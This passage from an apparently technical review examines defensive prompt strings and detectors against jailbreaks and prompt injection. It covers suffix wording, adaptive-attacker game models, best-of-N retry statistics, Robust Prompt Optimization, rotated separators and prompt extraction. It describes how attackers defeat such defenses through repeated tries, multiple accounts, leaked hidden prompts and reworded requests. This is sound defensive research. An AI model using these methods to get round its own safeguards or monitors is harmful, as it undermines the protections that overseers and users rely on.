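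Wording matters much more when the model's written answer is used as the verdict. Fomin had Llama-3.1-8B judge prompts using four differently worded instructions. The share of hidden instructions it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, while false alarms rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. Part of this is a change in how readily the model answers "unsafe". Training a new probe after each suffix cancels such a change, because the training also sets a new threshold. A searched string that works through the model's output, as AutoPrompt's does, can gain a great deal just by moving the threshold to suit the labels in one dataset.

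### Separating position from wording

If almost any suffix helps a detector, a search over thousands of suffixes will probably find one that outperforms using no suffix, even if its wording makes no difference. In that case, the right baseline is off-topic suffixes of the same length, just as random strings are the right baseline for a searched prompt.

Adding a suffix changes two things at once: where the probe takes its activations, and what text the model has processed by then. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix can't alter the activations at the end of the message. Placing the question before the message makes it possible to change one thing at a time:

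| | Activations from the end of the message | Activations from the end of a fixed neutral suffix |
|---|---|---|
| No question | baseline | effect of position |
| Question before the message | effect of the question | both together |

The probe's position alone is unlikely to explain everything. In experiments without a suffix, Fomin moved the probe four tokens later, past the fixed markers that open the model's reply. Detection rose from 42.8% to 65.0% on HarmBench but fell from 71.4% to 29.1% on a set of malicious emails. Overall accuracy fell by about three points.

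*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar control for directions that separate true statements from false ones. The full prompt put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the cue "Answer:" after it. Replacing the colon with a period made almost no difference to the directions. Without the cue, they were nearly the same as with no prompt at all, so the question alone had little effect. But the cue both moves the position and signals that an answer should follow, so this control doesn't separate those two effects either.

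A second experiment would vary the words and keep the position fixed. It would train a new probe for each of dozens of suffixes of each kind (questions about harm, questions about something else, off-topic facts and shuffled words), all with the same length and final tokens. If results vary as much within a kind as between kinds, the meaning of the question contributes little. Searched suffixes would be a fifth kind. The search, the choice of the winner and the final test would each need a separate group of sources, because a source used to choose the suffix is no longer unseen. David and Fomin report, as a preliminary finding without figures, that tailoring a suffix to particular benchmarks made it overfit.

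Nine datasets may be enough to compare two suffixes, but too few to measure precisely how much a suffix helps. On Llama, the gain from the malicious-or-benign question averaged 3.8 points, but it varied so much between datasets that the standard error is about 1.4 points. The difference between that question and the A-or-B version varied much less, with a standard error of about 0.5 points.

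## What changes when an attacker adapts

A held-out-source test uses messages whose writers knew nothing about the detector, whereas an adaptive attacker responds to it. One can model this as a game in which the defender fixes a string $s$ and the attacker then picks the worst input for it. The defender's best choice is the string that achieves

$$\min_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(s, x')\right]$$

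Here $x$ is a malicious message and $A(x)$ is the set of all versions of it that still serve the attacker's aim. The loss $\ell$ is 1 if $x'$ gets through and 0 if it doesn't. (A full version would also count errors on harmless messages, since otherwise a string that blocked everything would win.)

Under distribution shift, the corresponding quantity is the average $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\ell(s, x)]$ over new data $Q$, which weights each flaw by how often it occurs. Suppose a string fails on messages with an odd layout, and one message in 10,000 has that layout. The flaw adds at most 0.0001 to the average error, but in the game it can raise the error to 1, because an attacker can put any message into that layout. Li's worst-case objective for instructions lies between the two. It lets the mix of inputs change by a limited amount, whereas an attacker can send the worst input every time, even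 if no dataset contains it.

### Many tries

Suppose a detector misses 1% of attempts. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.95$$

To keep that chance at 5%, the detector could miss only about one attempt in 5,800.

Real tries are rarely independent. A detector with no randomness gives the same verdict if it sees the same message 300 times. If it always misses 1% of requests, however the attacker words them, and always catches the rest, then 1% get through no matter how many tries the attacker makes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines cases between this extreme and full independence. For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as in the formula above. The average of that chance over many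 requests shrank much more slowly, because a few requests were so unlikely to succeed on any one try that they kept failing after a great many.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of requests that succeed within $N$ tries is then

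$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$, the average chance per try is again 1%, but most requests are far below it. The share is about 29% after 300 tries and 44% after 3,000. In their tests, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 tries per request were off by less than two percentage points on average.

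Published success rates for repeated attacks on chat models are also lower than they would be if each try were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on that 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent tries would give 38% within ten and 99% within 100. For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports 17.8% on one try and 78.6% by the 200th when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, but no successes in 200 tries in a restricted coding environment. An attacker who learns from each failure may still exceed the independent rate by doing better on later tries than on the first.

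The fewer tries an attacker gets, the less likely one is to succeed. With ten independent tries, an attacker gets past the example detector 9.6% of the time. But an attacker with 30 accounts and ten tries on each is back to 300 tries. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that limits on retries help only if the service can link an attacker's accounts or make each try costly.

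### Who moves last

An attack string found by search needs to work only once, on a model that doesn't change during the search, while a defense string found the same way has to hold against every input an attacker might send. In Ball and colleagues' experiment, the average suffix worked on 1.4% of requests, which makes it a poor attack string. But if a defense string failed 1.4% of the time, an attacker would have a more than 98% chance of getting through at least once in 300 independent tries. The success of searched attack strings on new requests is therefore little reason to expect searched defense strings to hold against new attacks, even if the same algorithm finds both.

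The roles reverse when a developer patches a model against a known attack string, as probably happened with the GPT models. The string is now fixed, and the developer needs only one change that disables it. The attacker can then search again on the patched model. In general,

$$\max_{x} \min_{s} \ell(s, x) \;\le\; \min_{s} \max_{x} \ell(s, x)$$

The left side is the loss when the defender chooses the string already knowing the attacker's input, and the right side is the loss when the attacker chooses the input already knowing the string. Whoever chooses second does at least as well as they would by choosing first, and often better.

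### Robust Prompt Optimization

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, built the game into the search for a defense string. Their method, RPO, swaps tokens much as AutoPrompt does, but its score is the probability that the model refuses. The search ran on Llama-2-7B:

1. Attach the current 20-token suffix to 25 harmful requests.
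2. Every 50 rounds, apply several known attacks to the requests and keep whichever does the most damage with the suffix in place.
3. Swap tokens in the suffix to make refusals of the attacked requests more probable.
4. Stop after 500 rounds, and add the finished suffix to every user's message.

The second step approximates the maximum over $A(x)$ using only three kinds of attack: searched suffixes, requests reworded by a language model, and jailbreaks written by people. Zhou and colleagues report that RPO reduced the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, which has the same three kinds of attack, to 6% for GPT-4 and 0% for Llama-2. They also tested the suffix on HarmBench, which has more varied requests, with four kinds of attack that the search had not used. The table gives success rates in percent, and the HarmBench columns average over those four attacks.

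| Model | Rewording attack, no defense | Rewording attack, RPO | Unseen attacks, no defense | Unseen attacks, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82 | 16 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 6 | 21.1 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 6 | 14.8 | 13.5 |

On GPT-4, RPO cut the success rate of the familiar rewording attack by 44 percentage points, but that of the unseen attacks by only about one. RPO also helped less on new requests. When Zhou and colleagues ran the rewording attack on HarmBench's requests, RPO lowered its success rate on GPT-4 only from 33.8% to 31.2%. The 0% on Llama-2 is a small improvement, since no attack on JailbreakBench had exceeded 4% on that model without RPO.

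Zhou and colleagues tested attackers who could optimize against the finished defensive suffix. On Vicuna, the rewording attack's success rose from 16% to 20% and that of searched suffixes rose from 0% to 1%, while success on Llama-2 stayed at 0%. Another defense they compared, a filter that rejects improbable text, did worse under the same kind of test. It had cut the success of searched suffixes on Vicuna from 58% to 1%, but a version of the attack adapted to the filter reached 14%. The filter did almost nothing against the rewording attack, which produces readable text.

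The paper's theory gives less assurance than it appears to. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far RPO's benefit on the search requests can exceed its benefit on new ones. But RPO chooses its suffix using those same requests, so the argument needs a union bound, and with only 25 requests the resulting bound guarantees nothing. Another term accounts for later attackers who are stronger than those in the search. Zhou and colleagues say RPO's benefit may shrink against them, but their printed formula adds this term when it should subtract it.

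*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defenses, including RPO and two that relied on a secret. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve.

### Retraining and repeated search

A defender can also adapt. Arockiaraj and colleagues retrained a sentiment classifier in 100 rounds, each time searching for new triggers on the current model and adding them to the training reviews. In their summary, accuracy under trigger attack rose from 0.12 to 0.48. In their detailed results, it rose from 0.03 to 0.49, so the model still got about half of the attacked reviews wrong, while accuracy on ordinary reviews rose from 0.82 to 0.84. Verma and Agarwal's retrained model scored around 90% on SNLI, but they tested it on triggers found before the retraining. The tasks differ, so the comparison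 is only suggestive, but triggers from a new search are clearly a harder test than old ones.

The best result came from training only on reviews with triggers, without the original data. Arockiaraj and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness came from the dataset and not the model. This is weak evidence, because many of their triggers were words of praise such as "captivating", not artifacts. Retraining may have just taught the classifier to discount praise in the first few words.

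*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defense for chat models that is updated during an attack. A small model rewrites each incoming prompt and is trained further as refused prompts come in. Over 14 combinations of chat model and attack, the average success rate was 83% with no defense, 51% with the rewriter frozen and 32% with continued updates. The updates use only prompts that the chat model refuses, so an attack that works the first time does not improve the rewriter. Kaneko and colleagues also say that the defense's effect on entirely new kinds of attack is uncertain.

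### Secret and rotated strings

Keeping a defense string secret would deny the attacker a fixed target, but such secrets tend to leak. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that simple text-based attacks could reveal hidden prompts with high probability. *Just Ask* (2026) concludes that prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology. A string inside a separate detector may be harder to extract because the detector never writes a reply to the user, but the attacker still learns from which messages get through.

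Rotation accepts that the attacker may know the strings and hides only which one is in use. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, used a genetic search to find 84 pairs of separators, which mark where the user's text begins and ends. Each request gets a pair at random. If the list has $n$ pairs, an attacker who knows it gets through with probability

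$$P = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{p}$$

where $1/n$ is the chance of guessing the pair and $\bar{p}$ is the average chance of success after a wrong guess. With $n = 84$ and $\bar{p} = 5\%$, this is about 6.1%. A million pairs would lower it only to 5%, because rotation protects against guessing and nothing else. The measured success rates ranged from 1.8% on GPT-3.5 to 8.2% on Llama-3, but on a fixed collection of 1,200 attacks. The search had also scored separators on variants of the strongest attacks in that collection, so this was not a test on unseen attacks.

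Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, found that randomness made spam filters and intrusion detectors harder to evade. But it also gives each repeat of the same input a new chance to succeed, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. Suppose that 83 of 84 strings stop a certain message and one doesn't. A defender who picks one string at random and keeps it has an 83 in 84 chance of stopping the message every time. If the defender instead picks a string at random for each attempt, an attacker who sends the message 300 times gets it through at least once with probability $1 - (83/84)^{300}$, or about 97%. Lucas and colleagues studied three randomized defenses for image classifiers and found that versions without randomness were about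 as robust, although one had to alternate between three fixed noise patterns to match the original.

A leaked separator from a fixed list also remains usable in later requests. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) therefore generate a new pair of separators for every request in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*. On Llama-3.3-70B, this lowered one attack's success rate from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the change from 45% to 38% was not statistically significant. Using a new pair each time probably doesn't explain the drop on Llama, because the attack was a fixed text and no separators leaked in those runs. The new separators also look different from the old ones, which may be what helped. Since all 16 test inputs were written in advance, the experiment doesn't show how well the method works against an attacker who adapts to it.

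*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) describes a defense that uses searched strings as bait. The defender searches for words that would make good triggers, trains the classifier to react strongly to them, and trains a second classifier to recognize that reaction. An attacker's search should then lead to the bait. The defense is built for one kind of search, and *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) later presented triggers designed to evade the defense.

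### Evasion is not proof of an artifact

An attacker can get past a string even when the string doesn't rely on a dataset artifact. Spammers, as Yang notes, guess which features a filter uses and then change or remove them, and they can do this to real signs of spam too. Suppose one filter for fraudulent emails responds to exclamation marks and another responds to requests for bank details. The exclamation marks are an artifact, and a fraudster can drop them and lose nothing. The fraudster has to keep the request for bank details, since it is the purpose of the email, but can phrase it so indirectly that the filter misses it. In terms of the game, every message in $A(x)$ contains the request in some form, and the filter fails because it doesn't recognize all the forms.

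To find out what a probe string relied on, one would have to examine what the attacker changed. If the request is as plain as before and only the layout or tone is different, the string probably relied on an artifact or on a quirk of the model. If human readers also have trouble finding the request, the string may have used a real feature that the attacker hid.

Success on a new dataset also doesn't show that a string would withstand an adaptive attacker, because the people who wrote the data weren't trying to evade it. Fomin therefore treats held-out-source tests as a measure of static shift and adaptive attacks as a complementary check. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a public challenge in which a fixed defense prompt on Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success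 rate per try would almost certainly be below 0.1%. Willison warns that this record guarantees nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach, whose attempts would come from a different distribution.
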